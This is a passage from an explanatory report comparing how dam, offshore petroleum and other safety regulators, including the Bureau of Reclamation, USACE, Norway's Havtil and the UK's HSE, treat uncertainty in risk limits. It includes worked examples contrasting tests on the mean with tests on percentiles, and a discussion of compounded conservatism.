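The Bureau's chart shows a band of uncertainty around the dam's total risk. Until 2022, a spreadsheet calculated the bottom of the band by adding up the lower bounds for all the failure modes, and the top by adding up the upper bounds. The Bureau ended this practice partly because the sum of several percentiles is not generally the same percentile of the total. Users also treated the bands as objective, and some hesitated to change a band even when it did not fit what the team knew. The team now chooses the band instead of having the spreadsheet calculate it.

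A band based on honest judgement is better than a miscalculated one. But the new bands have no stated percentage, so nobody can check whether later estimates fall inside them as often as they should.

The Bureau of Reclamation had earlier tried to write guidelines that used both the mean and a measure of spread. According to its 2019 manual, it found no rational basis for combining them and kept the mean as an index for ranking dams. Under the 2011 guidelines, uncertainty did not affect the comparison with the line, but it did affect priorities. Engineers considered how far the range extended above the line and how far apart the mean and median were.

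The Bureau is more cautious about construction work, which may temporarily lower a dam's crest or block its spillway. It can avoid much of this risk by changing the work or lowering the reservoir, so it tells analysts to consider high estimates of the loads. For example, they might plan for the 99th-percentile estimate of the 100-year flood instead of the mean estimate of the 1,000-year flood.

### A tenfold margin for modified dams

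When the Bureau modifies a dam to make it safer, its rule of thumb is that the mean risk afterwards should be no more than a tenth of the guideline. This margin makes it less likely that the Bureau will have to modify the dam again if more people move downstream or later studies find that floods or earthquakes are worse than engineers thought.

The margin also covers a lot of epistemic uncertainty. If the mean is a tenth of the guideline, the chance that the true risk exceeds the guideline is at most 10%, whatever the shape of the distribution, because a larger chance would by itself raise the mean above a tenth of the guideline. For a lognormal distribution, the chance is at most about 1.6%, however wide the spread. A tenfold margin on the mean is therefore at least as strict as a 95th-percentile test for any lognormal estimate, although neither accounts for a failure mode the engineers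 left out.

The Bureau does not always require the full margin. In 2011 it suggested that a smaller improvement might be appropriate if reducing the risk by another factor of ten would raise the cost more than tenfold. In 2022 its example was a cost that more than doubled, a much easier test to meet. Existing dams that the Bureau hasn't modified don't need the margin.

### How other agencies plot dam risk

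The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) also runs a large dam safety programme. In its dam safety regulation, USACE (2014) adopted the same thresholds of 1 in 10,000 per year and 0.001 expected deaths per year, but called risks above them unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. It also applies a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year to the person most at risk.

The Corps also plots an F-N curve, which shows the yearly probability of an accident that kills N or more people. The limit for ten or more deaths is 1 in 10,000 per year, and it falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. The eroding dam would meet this limit. Its yearly probability of killing 15 or more people is 6 in 100,000, against a limit of 6.7 in 100,000, and its yearly probability of killing 60 or more is 1 in 100,000, against a limit of 1.7 in 100,000. But the dam exceeds the guideline of 0.001 expected deaths,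 because that guideline applies to the sum of the expected deaths from both failure modes.

The reverse cannot happen on the sloping part of the line, because if the probability of N or more deaths were above 0.001/N, those accidents alone would cause more than 0.001 expected deaths per year. This partly supports the Bureau of Reclamation's view that F-N curves convey no unique information. But a curve shows how likely the largest disasters are, which a single average does not.

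The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates non-federal hydropower dams, used F-N plots in its 2016 guidelines, as did the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) in its 2022 edition. The 2015 federal guidelines describe both F-N curves and charts like the Bureau's, and allow each agency to set its own procedures. Analysts can plot either a mean F-N curve, as they do for the nuclear waste repository, or a high-percentile one, so choosing an F-N curve does not determine which statistic to use.

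ANCOLD's 2003 edition, which the Corps adapted, allowed the person most at risk to face an annual risk of up to 1 in 10,000 from an existing dam, but only 1 in 100,000 from a new or greatly enlarged one. For existing dams, its F-N limit stopped falling at 1 in 100,000 per year, which ANCOLD considered the lowest risk that owners could realistically assure. The Bureau's line continues down to 1 in a million.

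The Corps's own advice for estimates whose range crosses the line refers to a "range of means", the different averages that result from different assumptions or readings of the data. *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), a Corps bulletin with an expiry date of October 2024, gives only general advice on uncertainty.

| Guidance | What engineers compare with the guidelines | If the range crosses the line |
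|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation, 2011 | Mean failure probability and mean life loss | Consider how far the range extends above the line when setting priorities |
| Bureau of Reclamation, 2022 | Best estimates of the same two measures | Judge whether new information could change the decision, and study first if it could |
| USACE, 2014 | Failure probability, individual risk, F-N curve and average life loss | Decide whether the part above the line justifies action; at least study the dam if the range reaches the zone for urgent action |
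| USACE, 2022 | Estimates of individual and societal risk | Take uncertainty into account, especially near the lines |

Neither agency requires the upper end of the range of risk estimates to be below the guidelines. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that analysts sometimes estimate the probability that a dam's risk exceeds the guidelines. The Bureau uses this probability only as extra information for managers, although it would be a natural basis for a confidence requirement.

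### Oroville and the limits of judgement

In February 2017, the spillway of the state-owned Oroville Dam in California suffered severe damage. The dam held, but more than 180,000 people had to leave their homes, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the independent team that investigated the incident criticised this kind of risk analysis for relying too heavily on "inherently fallible" engineering judgement. Other critics have warned that cognitive biases can skew experts' estimates.

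The Bureau replies that its experts estimate the chances of simple physical events rather than abstract statistical parameters. It adds that the estimates are only one part of the safety case, so an error of a factor of two or three should rarely change a decision.

Errors may often be larger than that. If the team analysing the eroding dam had underestimated each of the four probabilities by a factor of two, the result would be 16 times too low. The teams that analysed the ammonia store disagreed by far more than that about a single pipe. As the Bureau says, a safety case can expose a number that makes no sense. But the same engineers usually estimate the probabilities, judge how much confidence to place in them and write the safety case, so one mistaken belief about the dam can affect all three.

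The severe damage at Oroville also exposed a gap in the Bureau's analyses, which had traditionally covered only failures that would release the reservoir. The Bureau now also looks for incidents that are unlikely to kill anyone directly but could cause major disruption or cost. It ranks them by likelihood and economic damage on a simple grid, with no numeric threshold for action.

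## Offshore petroleum: from acceptance criteria to uncertainty

Norway's offshore regulator, like the Bureau of Reclamation, wants engineers to judge how far they can trust a risk estimate. But in Norway, most of those engineers work for oil companies, which set many of their own numeric limits. The regulator has been called Havtil since 2024 and was previously the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (Petroleumstilsynet).

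In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized in the North Sea and killed 123 people. In *Safety regulation in the oil and gas industry* (2023), Bjørnar Heide, a risk specialist at Norway's regulator, traces the present system to that disaster. Heide describes how Norway moved from detailed technical rules to goals and required companies to use risk analysis to show how they would meet those goals.

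### Limits chosen by the companies

A risk acceptance criterion is an upper limit that a company compares with its calculated risk. Companies on the Norwegian shelf have used such criteria since 1981, according to Haugen's *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia* (2021). For workers, the limit often applies to the fatal accident rate, the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Someone who spends 3,000 hours a year on a platform with a rate of 10 has a 3 in 10,000 chance of dying there each year, about a third of HSE's limit for workers.

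Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* requires companies to set criteria for the risk to personnel, the loss of main safety functions, acute pollution and damage to third parties, but it gives no numeric values.

The regulator does set one figure itself, for the main safety functions, which people need in order to survive an accident and get away. Havtil's *§ 7 Main safety functions* lists five:

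- preventing an accident from spreading and injuring people outside the immediate fire area
- keeping the main structure standing
- protecting the rooms from which staff fight the accident
- protecting the safe areas
- keeping open at least one escape route from every area where there are people

Under Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, no accidental or environmental load with a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 or more may cause the loss of one of these functions. Suppose that analysts estimate how long fires on a platform would last:

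| Fire lasts longer than | Estimated frequency per year |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 in 10,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60 minutes | 0.2 in 10,000 |

A wall that protects the only escape route then has to withstand a 30-minute fire. If the true frequencies were all five times higher, the wall would have to withstand a 60-minute fire. The rule doesn't specify whether to use a mean, a median or a high percentile, so two companies with the same evidence could build different walls.

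Heide notes that the limit applies to each category of load separately. If fires, explosions, ship collisions and extreme waves were each at the limit, a platform could lose a main safety function 4 times in 10,000 years on average and still comply. The amendments that Havtil (2026) put out for consultation change neither the figure nor the companies' duty to set their own criteria.

### The 2015 definition

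Until 2015, the regulator's guidance defined risk as "a combination of probability and consequence". It now defines risk as "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". *Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* (2019) compares the two versions.

The regulator, Petroleumstilsynet, gave its reasons in *Risikobegrepet i petroleumsvirksomheten* (2016). Its inspectors had met companies that satisfied their criteria by a wide margin and argued that they had no reason to invest in reducing risk further. For some, meeting the criterion seemed to have become a goal in itself. Others used risk analysis to justify decisions they had already made. The regulator wanted companies to stop treating probabilities "mechanically", because this concealed uncertainty. It added that a calculation of major accident risk will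 always show a low probability, very serious consequences and almost unlimited uncertainty, which people know without the analysis.

The regulator called the new definition a clarification that brought no new requirements, which is legally accurate. The definition is in guidance, and companies still have to meet their acceptance criteria whatever the cost. Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, last amended in 2011, already required them to reduce risk further unless the cost was significantly disproportionate, and to choose solutions that reduce uncertainty when they know too little about the effects of a solution. In 2015 the regulator changed its account of what a good risk analysis should contain.

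### Equal numbers, unequal knowledge

Much of the theory behind the new definition comes from Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis at the University of Stavanger. Aven treats a probability as an analyst's judgement, based on background knowledge such as data, models and assumptions. The analyst calculates P(A | K), the probability of an accident A given the knowledge K. Two estimates can be equal even though one rests on much better knowledge.

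A full description of risk therefore has three parts, written (C′, Q, K). C′ is the set of consequences the analyst considers, Q is a measure of uncertainty about them, and K is the knowledge that supports both. Q can combine a probability with a rating of how strong that knowledge is.

According to *Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment*, under the industry's guideline for oil-spill analysis, analysts were to take blowout frequencies from historical data without modelling the causes. A company could therefore use the same frequency for a well in the North Sea and for one near the Arctic ice edge, where icing, icebergs and sudden storms make past experience less relevant. The frequency is less trustworthy for the Arctic well, but the number alone doesn't show this.

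Petroleumstilsynet gives the example of a stranger in the street who offers a dice game. The player wins 6,000 kroner on any number from one to five, but pays 24,000 kroner on a six. With a fair die, the player would gain 1,000 kroner on average. But the five-in-six chance of winning doesn't show whether the die is fair, whether the money is real, or whether an accomplice is waiting to steal the player's wallet.

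A Bayesian could object that the player should simply include these doubts in the probability. If the player sees a 10% chance that the die always lands on six, the probability of a six is

0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 = 25%,

and the game loses 1,500 kroner on average. NASA's reliance on the mean follows the same reasoning.

The objection is sound in principle, but analysts rarely have a probability that includes every doubt. They usually calculate as if their assumptions were true, and they may have no good basis for putting a number on the doubt. If the player puts the chance of a crooked die at only 1%, the average gain is 750 kroner, so the decision depends on a figure that the player has more or less made up.

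Some overconfidence has a simpler statistical cause. *Facets of risk* (2015), an issue of Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's magazine, describes a film the industry association made to explain the new thinking. A hiker wonders whether to step onto Kjeragbolten, a boulder wedged in a crevasse about 1,000 metres above sea level. An expert points out that nobody has ever fallen off and puts the risk at 1 in 100 billion. The hiker objects that the expert has ignored wind gusts, balance and the state of the hiker's shoes.

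According to the magazine, several thousand people had stepped onto the rock. If the number were 5,000, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of falling would be about 6 in 10,000, or 60 million times the expert's figure. Calculating the bound would therefore have shown that the expert's figure was falsely precise, but the hiker still would not have known whether the wind that day made the record irrelevant.

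### Rating the strength of knowledge

In 2009, Roger Flage and Aven published a scheme that uses four conditions to rate knowledge as strong, medium or weak. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and scientists understand the phenomena well. It is weak if at least one of these is true: the assumptions are crude simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or the phenomena are poorly understood. Cases in between are medium.

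Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Integrated and unified risk management in the petroleum industry*, a memorandum from 2018, combines such a rating with the acceptance criterion. It summarises a rule from the industry association, which works like this:

| Strength of knowledge | Estimate slightly below the criterion | Estimate far below the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Met | Met |
| Medium | Not met | Met |
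| Weak | Not met | Not met |

Suppose a company plans a platform in icy water. It calculates that drifting ice would destroy the main structure 4 times in 100,000 years, well below a criterion of 10 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that ships will tow away nine out of ten threatening icebergs, but nobody has tried this there in winter storms. The company has few seasons of ice data, and its experts disagree about the forces involved. Because its knowledge is weak, the company doesn't meet the criterion.

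If towing worked only half the time, five times as many icebergs would get through and the frequency would be 20 in 100,000, twice the limit. If years of measurements and full-scale trials instead settled the experts' disagreement and showed that towing works eight times in ten, the estimate would double to 8 in 100,000. But the company would then meet the criterion, because its knowledge would be strong.

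The rule can be stricter than a test on the mean. If the company saw a 30% chance that towing works only half the time, and otherwise trusted its calculation, the mean would be

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 in 100,000,

which is below the limit. The rating would still fail the platform. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's approach to dams, by contrast, low confidence usually leads to further study.

Neither the rating nor the rule is precise. The memorandum doesn't specify how large a "big margin" is, and a company rates its own knowledge. *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a presentation by Ersdal, another specialist at the regulator, gives a definition that would be easier to check. Knowledge is strong if different teams get the same result when they choose their own methods and data. It is medium if they agree only when those choices are restricted. It is weak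 if the analysis can only compare alternatives and give some insight into the risk.

By this standard, the teams that analysed the ammonia store did not have strong knowledge of the ten-inch pipe, since their choices of method and data led to very different estimates. Dutch analysts get matching results from their prescribed method, but under Ersdal's definition this would show medium knowledge at best. Agreement between teams that choose their own methods and data is better evidence, although they could all make the same mistake.

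### The case against acceptance criteria

In 2020 the regulator commissioned an evaluation to help it decide whether to keep, adjust or abolish the criteria. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) criticized the criteria in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier*, which is unsurprising given Aven's role in developing the alternative. They acknowledged that a clear upper limit makes expectations easy to communicate and decisions more consistent, and can stop companies from sacrificing safety to short-term interests. But they found that companies largely used risk analyses for "trivial" verification, comparing results with criteria they obviously met.

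Abrahamsen and colleagues mainly argue that a limit on probability can take only limited account of uncertainty. The numbers may be reliable for familiar technology, but engineers already know which designs work, so the regulator could specify those instead. For new technology, the evidence behind the numbers is too weak to base decisions on. They conclude that numeric upper limits may be suitable only where uncertainty is fairly small.

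That leaves out many cases in the middle, where engineers know enough to make a useful estimate but have no standard design to copy. In the presentation, Ersdal accepts that quantitative analysis can be valuable there if people also make qualitative judgements. A limit can also be useful when an estimate is very uncertain. If the whole plausible range is above the limit, as with the Bureau's dam near an active fault, engineers can reject the design without knowing the risk precisely.

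Another argument is that a company has a commercial reason to choose a weak criterion, because a major accident often costs society more than it costs the company. Once the company's calculations are within that criterion, the criterion gives it no incentive to improve further. Ersdal adds that a company with limited resources may drop safety measures that would be more useful to meet a criterion.

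The first part of this argument is convincing, but it is mainly a case against letting companies choose their own limits. One option Ersdal lists is for the regulator to set the criteria and keep tightening them. That would remove companies' incentive to choose a weak limit, but the regulator would need good enough data to choose the numbers.

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest a qualitative criterion instead. A company would have to argue that its risk is no higher than the level established in the industry. It would consider possible events, consequences, barriers, probabilities, knowledge, uncertainty and the platform's ability to withstand surprises.

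### Enforcing a judgement

Without a numerical test, a regulator may find it hard to show that a company has broken the rules. Ersdal concedes that inspections could become more difficult because the criteria a company has used aren't always easy to see.

Subsea isolation valves, for example, sit on a pipeline near a platform and can cut off the oil and gas in the pipe during an accident. Their absence was one reason the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 was so severe, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway. No Norwegian rule specifically requires them, and companies often leave them out because they are expensive and the accidents they protect against are rare.

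The regulator's memorandum rejects decisions based only on expected costs and benefits. A company should install a safety measure if it is cheap, or if its cost is not significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction. If the measure fails both tests, the company should still consider it when uncertainty is large or when it would make the platform more robust. For the valve, this means considering the worst case and how well the company understands the risk. The memorandum states that the valve won't always be necessary. An inspector could therefore criticise a company for skipping this assessment, but would struggle to prove that a well-argued decision not to install the valve was wrong.

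The reply to this objection is that the old test was weaker than it looked, because a company could fit its calculation to the answer it wanted. The regulator had seen companies use analysis to defend decisions they had already made, which supports this reply to some extent. When a company chooses the limit, the model and much of the data, the regulator can show a numerical breach only if the company's own calculation exceeds that limit, so it would lose little by removing the test.

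The reply is much weaker for the regulator's own figure of 1 in 10,000, which a company can't relax. It also doesn't show that judgements are harder to manipulate, since a company that would adjust a failure rate to pass could just as easily describe its knowledge as strong. An independent second analysis, as Ersdal's definition implies, would make it harder to overstate that knowledge. Norway has also kept specific technical rules, which are easier still to enforce because a company can't omit a required fire wall by calculating that a fire is unlikely.

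### What companies did next

The industry soon used the new definition to argue for less calculation. In Norwegian Oil and Gas's *Enhanced risk assessment and management* (2015), a working group that included Aven reported that detailed risk analyses often arrived after companies had made the decisions they were meant to inform. Analysts also started almost from scratch each time, making little use of decades of experience with similar platforms.

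The group recommended replacing detailed probability calculations and checks against limits such as 1 in 10,000 with methods suited to how much engineers knew. It sorted designs into standard, "standard+" and novel. Engineers would design for "worst credible events", such as a severe fire they considered possible, without calculating their probability. For standard designs, they could take these events from existing platforms. They would then look for surprises, including any sign that a supposedly standard platform was not standard.

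This resembles HSE's practice of assuming an accident will happen when its likelihood is very uncertain. It avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide which events are credible. An engineer who designs for a 30-minute fire and dismisses a two-hour fire has made a judgement about probability without writing it down. Ersdal recommends giving the concept a firmer professional foundation.

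The companies continued this work in a project on simplified risk analysis called RISP. *RISP report* (Samdal, 2023) updated the project's 2019 report and some of its models and guidelines. The working group's complaint was reasonable, because a precise estimate can do little to improve a design that is already fixed, though companies also have an interest in cheaper analysis.

The regulator's own evidence on companies' behaviour is mixed. In 2023 Heide reported that companies paid more attention to uncertainty and to the quality of their analyses, and that risk management had become less mechanical. But he saw that they still focused strongly on acceptance criteria and tended to stop once their calculations met them. Ersdal expected common practice to change little under any of the regulatory options unless the regulator explained the alternative with practical examples.

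None of this shows whether the new definition has prevented accidents. Haugen points out that safety on the Norwegian shelf improved greatly over 40 years, but that companies and regulators changed so many things at once that nobody can say for certain which changes worked. The same problem makes it hard to credit the old criteria with the improvement. In December 2023 Proactima, the consultancy behind the 2020 evaluation, gave the regulator another report, *Risikoakseptkriterier*, on the advantages and disadvantages of four approaches, ranging from rules based mainly on general principles to more extensive requirements for acceptance criteria.

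### The British temporary refuge

Britain kept a numerical limit and made it part of the safety case. After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. An installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its case. Each installation must also have a temporary refuge where people can shelter from fire, smoke and explosions while preparing to evacuate.

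Under HSE's offshore guidance, the frequency of accidents that make the refuge unusable before people have had time to leave should not exceed the order of 1 in 1,000 per year. This limit is ten times the Norwegian figure, but it covers all types of accident together, while the Norwegian figure applies to each load category separately. A Norwegian platform with four load categories, each at its limit, would have a total of 4 in 10,000 per year, so the difference could be a factor of 2.5. The Norwegian figure also covers escape routes and the main structure.

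The British limit has no confidence level. The phrase "the order of" allows some imprecision, much as it does in aircraft certification. Under ALARP, operators have to keep reducing the risk even below the limit.

The result also depends on how long the refuge has to last, which the operator states in the safety case. Suppose accidents would make a refuge unusable within 30 minutes at a frequency of 0.4 in 1,000 per year, and within an hour at 3 in 1,000. An operator who assumes that everyone can leave in 30 minutes meets the limit. If injured workers or a storm could delay the evacuation to an hour, the frequency for the same refuge is three times the limit. A 90% confidence bound on the frequency of fires would not reveal this problem, but an inspector could find it by asking the operator to demonstrate the evacuation.

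## One estimate judged by each rule

Regulators' targets are hard to compare directly because they cover different events and different people, so this section applies each rule to the same estimate. At the facility in the opening example, the frequency of a serious accident has a median of 3 in a million per year, a mean of 8 and a 95th percentile of 30, and the target is 10. Frequencies below use the same unit unless otherwise stated.

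The table simplifies the rules. It replaces each regime's target with 10, keeps only how the regime handles uncertainty, and treats the confidence bounds of functional safety as percentiles of the analyst's belief.

| Rule, simplified | Figure compared with 10 | Verdict | What is averaged | Stated confidence | If the figure is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, loss of crew | Mean: 8 | Passes | Possible values of the risk | None | Company changes the design or NASA grants an exception |
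| FAA, catastrophic failures | Any justified estimate, perhaps from 3 to 30 | Passes, since the FAA may accept up to three times the target | Flights over the life of the fleet | None | Manufacturer changes the design or defends the figure |
| NRC, safety goals | Mean: 8 | Passes | Possible values of the frequency | None | No automatic penalty |
| HSE, planning advice | Cautious best estimate | Depends on the inputs | Weather and other chance events | None | HSE advises against new housing |
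| Dutch risk contour | Result of the prescribed calculation | Depends on the prescribed inputs | Weather and accident scenarios | None for the total | Authorities may not allow homes |
| IEC 61508, failure data | 70th percentile: 6.3 | Passes | Hours of use across similar devices | 70% | Engineers improve the design or test more often |
| IEC 61508, Route 2H | 90th percentile: 18 | Fails | Hours of use across similar devices | More than 90% | Engineers improve the system until it passes |
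| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | Upper confidence limit on the mean: about 9.9 with 300 runs | Passes | Possible repositories | 95%, for sampling error only | EPA can refuse to recertify the site |
| Reactor simulation, 95/95 | 95th percentile: 30 | Fails | Nothing | 95% confidence in the 95th percentile | Analysts can't claim that the reactor is within the limit |
| Bureau of Reclamation, existing dam | Mean: 8 | Passes | Possible values of the risk | Separate judgement | Further study or repairs |
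| Bureau of Reclamation, modified dam | Mean: 8, against a tenth of the target | Fails | Possible values of the risk | Separate judgement | More work, unless it costs too much |
| Norwegian offshore industry | Mean: 8, with a rating of knowledge | Passes only if knowledge is strong | Not specified | Strong, medium or weak | Company must reduce the risk |

There is about an 80% chance that the true frequency is below 10. In *Dealing with Uncertainty Rising Out of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Solomon, Nelson and Kastenberg (1983) proposed a measure of this kind to NRC staff and called it "confidence in risk". The facility passes a rule that requires less than 80% confidence and fails one that requires much more.

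The FAA row has a range because the FAA doesn't specify a statistic. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, wrote in *Treatment of Uncertainties Versus Point Values in the PRA-Related Decisionmaking Process* (1997) that a single figure is unambiguous only if it summarises a probability distribution, as a mean or a percentile does. The committee thought ill-defined "best estimates" had limited use, and it advised against basing a decision on the summary figure alone.

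Some of the passes depend on where the analyst sets the 95th percentile. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns that when evidence is sparse, a precise distribution can give a misleading impression of objectivity. If the analyst had set the 95th percentile at 45 instead of 30, a value few experts could rule out, the mean would rise from 8 to 11.6 and the facility would fail every test on the mean. It would still pass at the 70th percentile, which would be 7.1.

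The verdict can also depend on which claim has to be proved. In its groundwater guidance, EPA mainly uses the lower confidence limit to monitor whether a site complies, and the upper limit to check a clean-up. In the first case the evidence has to show that contamination is above the standard, and in the second that it is below. If the facility's regulator required 90% confidence either way, the lower limit would be 0.5 and the upper limit 18, so nobody could show either that the facility misses the target or that it meets it.

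### How bounds combine

Means are easy to add. Two facilities like this one have a combined mean of 16, whether or not their uncertainties are related.

Percentiles generally don't add. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined 95th percentile is a little over 50, not 60, because both frequencies are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once. Adding the medians gives 6, which is too low, because the combined median is about 8. Percentiles add exactly if the uncertainties are fully dependent, for example because both frequencies rise and fall with the same unknown property of a valve.

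Multiplication has a larger effect. Suppose the analyst calculated the facility's frequency by multiplying three independent lognormal factors with equal spread, such as how often a pipe leaks, how likely the gas is to ignite and how likely the alarm is to fail. If s is the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √3 × s, because high and low values partly cancel. Setting every factor z standard deviations above its median raises the product's logarithm by 3 × z × s, so the product is

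3zs / (√3 × s) = √3 × z

standard deviations above its own median. For the 90th percentile z is 1.28, which puts the product 2.22 standard deviations up, near the 99th percentile.

| Each factor set at its | Product | Percentile if the factors are independent | Percentile if they are fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70th percentile | 10.7 | 82nd | 70th |
| 90th percentile | 67 | 99th | 90th |

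When the inputs are fully dependent, cautious inputs add no extra confidence to the result. The analyst gets 67 in both cases, but with 90% confidence under full dependence and 99% in the other case. The analyst therefore can't determine the confidence in the result from the confidence in each input without also knowing how the inputs are related.

The same estimate can pass or fail a rule that requires "70% confidence" without specifying whether that applies to each factor or to the result. If the factors are independent, applying it to each one gives 10.7, which fails, while applying it to the result gives 6.3, which passes.

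The HSE row has no verdict because the result depends on how many factors lack good evidence. If one does, and the analyst sets it at its 90th percentile and the others at their medians, the estimate is 8.5 and the facility passes. If two do, and both are set at their 90th percentiles, the estimate is 24 and the facility fails.

In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) writes that how much caution compounds depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) measured this compounding partly by dividing the result from cautious inputs by the true value at the same percentile. In the example this ratio is 67/18, or 3.7. In five simulation studies from the literature, Cullen found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less noticeably in others.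 It compounds little when one input accounts for most of the uncertainty.

Multiplying several inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, can even give a result below the mean. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix that one committee member wrote on behalf of several, considers inputs so uncertain that their means exceed their 95th percentiles. The result falls further below the mean with each such input that is multiplied in at its 95th percentile. Critics are therefore wrong to assume that a chain of upper bounds always overstates the average risk, though few engineering inputs are this uncertain.

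### A high percentile instead of the mean

Abramson, who preferred a high percentile such as the 85th, judged a summary figure by four criteria: whether it reflects uncertainty, is stable, is conservative and provides a constant level of assurance. The mean does worst on the last criterion. It is at the 63rd percentile if the 95th percentile is three times the median, and at the 85th if the 95th percentile is thirty times the median. In the example, it is at the 76th. Two plants can therefore pass the same test on the mean but have quite different chances of meeting the target. The example's 85th percentile is 12.8, so the facility would fail Abramson's 85th-percentile test.

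Abramson is also right that the mean is less stable than the 85th percentile. Raising the analyst's 95th percentile from 30 to 45 increases the mean by 45% but the 85th percentile by only 29%. Earthquake studies for American nuclear plants show the mean's sensitivity on a larger scale. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, describe two sets of studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s, by the Electric Power Research Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The medians for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's wider ranges gave significantly higher means. In 1992 a reviewer, Cornell, suggested multiplying the median by a mean-to-median ratio from studies whose uncertainty was better established.

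Howard (1988) argues against this in *Uncertainty about Probability*, saying that logical consistency requires using the mean for a single event when no further information is available. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* also argues that describing uncertainty about a probability often has no value for the decision. But Howard's argument applies only to a single event. The chance of several accidents among similar plants depends on the spread as well as the mean, because one accident is evidence that all of the plants are more dangerous than people thought. If many facilities shared the example's unknown frequency and one soon had an accident, the mean for the others would rise from 8 to about 57.

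A more damaging objection to percentiles comes from the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of methods for assessing earthquake hazards. Percentiles depend on what the analyst classifies as lack of knowledge, and that choice is partly arbitrary. Suppose one analyst treats earthquakes near a plant as random events and calculates a damage frequency of 8, with no uncertainty about it. A second analyst, with the same evidence, models a hidden fault that has a 20% chance of existing. The frequency is 36 if the fault exists and 1 if it doesn't. The mean is still

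0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 1 = 8,

but the 85th percentile is now 36. The plant passes with one model and fails with the other, although nobody has learned anything new. A percentile rule can work only if the regulator also specifies which uncertainties the analyst must treat as chance.

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* concludes that the mean is always preferable if a decision needs a single figure. The National Academies panel doesn't go quite that far. It accepts extra caution when new research could change the mean during a project's life, because rebuilding a finished plant to meet a higher estimate costs far more than an owner would gain from a lower one. The case for this caution depends on how much people might learn later rather than on how uncertain they are today. The panel suggests comparing the means that different experts would calculate now, as an imperfect guide to how far the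 estimate might move.

The result of a percentile test also doesn't depend on how large the worst values are, as the example of a small doubt about a design fault showed. In the lognormal example, the top 15% of values contribute about 64% of the mean.

### Limits on both the mean and a percentile

One recommendation for hazardous waste sites addresses this gap by limiting both the mean and an upper percentile. Its proponents objected that some agencies looked only at the 95th percentile. They were concerned with how risk varies between people, but the reasoning also applies to uncertainty about a single frequency. An estimate with a small chance of a very high frequency would fail the limit on the mean, and the opening example, whose mean passes, would fail the limit on the percentile.

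The limits on the mean and the 95th percentile need to be different. The 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is never more than 3.9 times its mean. If the limit on the mean is 10, a limit of 40 on the 95th percentile would never reject a lognormal estimate whose mean is within its limit. If both limits are 10, the limit on the mean matters only for extremely uncertain estimates. A limit of 25 on the 95th percentile would make both tests useful, and the example would fail the 95th percentile test.

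The best reply is that the second limit counts the same uncertainty twice. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, prefers the mean alone because it already rises to a higher percentile of the distribution as uncertainty grows. According to a National Academies report, mean estimates minimise the social cost of errors, whereas upper bounds lead to overspending on risk control but also to less harm to health.

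Whether the extra protection is worth the money depends on how people weigh the two errors. The National Academies appendix gives the example of a traveller who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late. That preference is a good reason for some caution, but not necessarily for a second limit. A regulator could get much the same effect by lowering the limit on the mean, which would also avoid the arbitrary results that percentiles can produce. The case for two limits is stronger when the percentile describes variation between people, because the average can be low even when one group is at very high risk.

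### Setting the number and the statistic together

The example meets a limit of 5 on the median but misses a limit of 25 on the 95th percentile, even though the median limit sounds much stricter. A facility with the same spread and a median of exactly 5 would have a 95th percentile of 50, twice the limit of 25.

No fixed conversion between statistics works for every estimate. The table shows which limits would be equivalent to a limit of 10 on the mean for lognormal estimates with three different spreads:

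| Statistic | 95th percentile is 3 times the median | 10 times, as in the example | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 85th percentile | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 24 | 38 | 35 |

If a regulator changes the statistic but keeps the numeric target, the rule therefore becomes stricter or looser by an amount that varies from site to site.

EPA's rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, show how easily this could happen. For the first 10,000 years, EPA compared the mean projected dose with a limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year. In 2005 it proposed comparing the median with a limit of 3.5 millisieverts a year for later periods. The proposed limit was 23 times higher. For an estimate with the example's spread, switching from the mean to the median would have loosened it by a further factor of 2.7, making it about 62 times looser overall.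 The final version, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the later limit to 1 millisievert.

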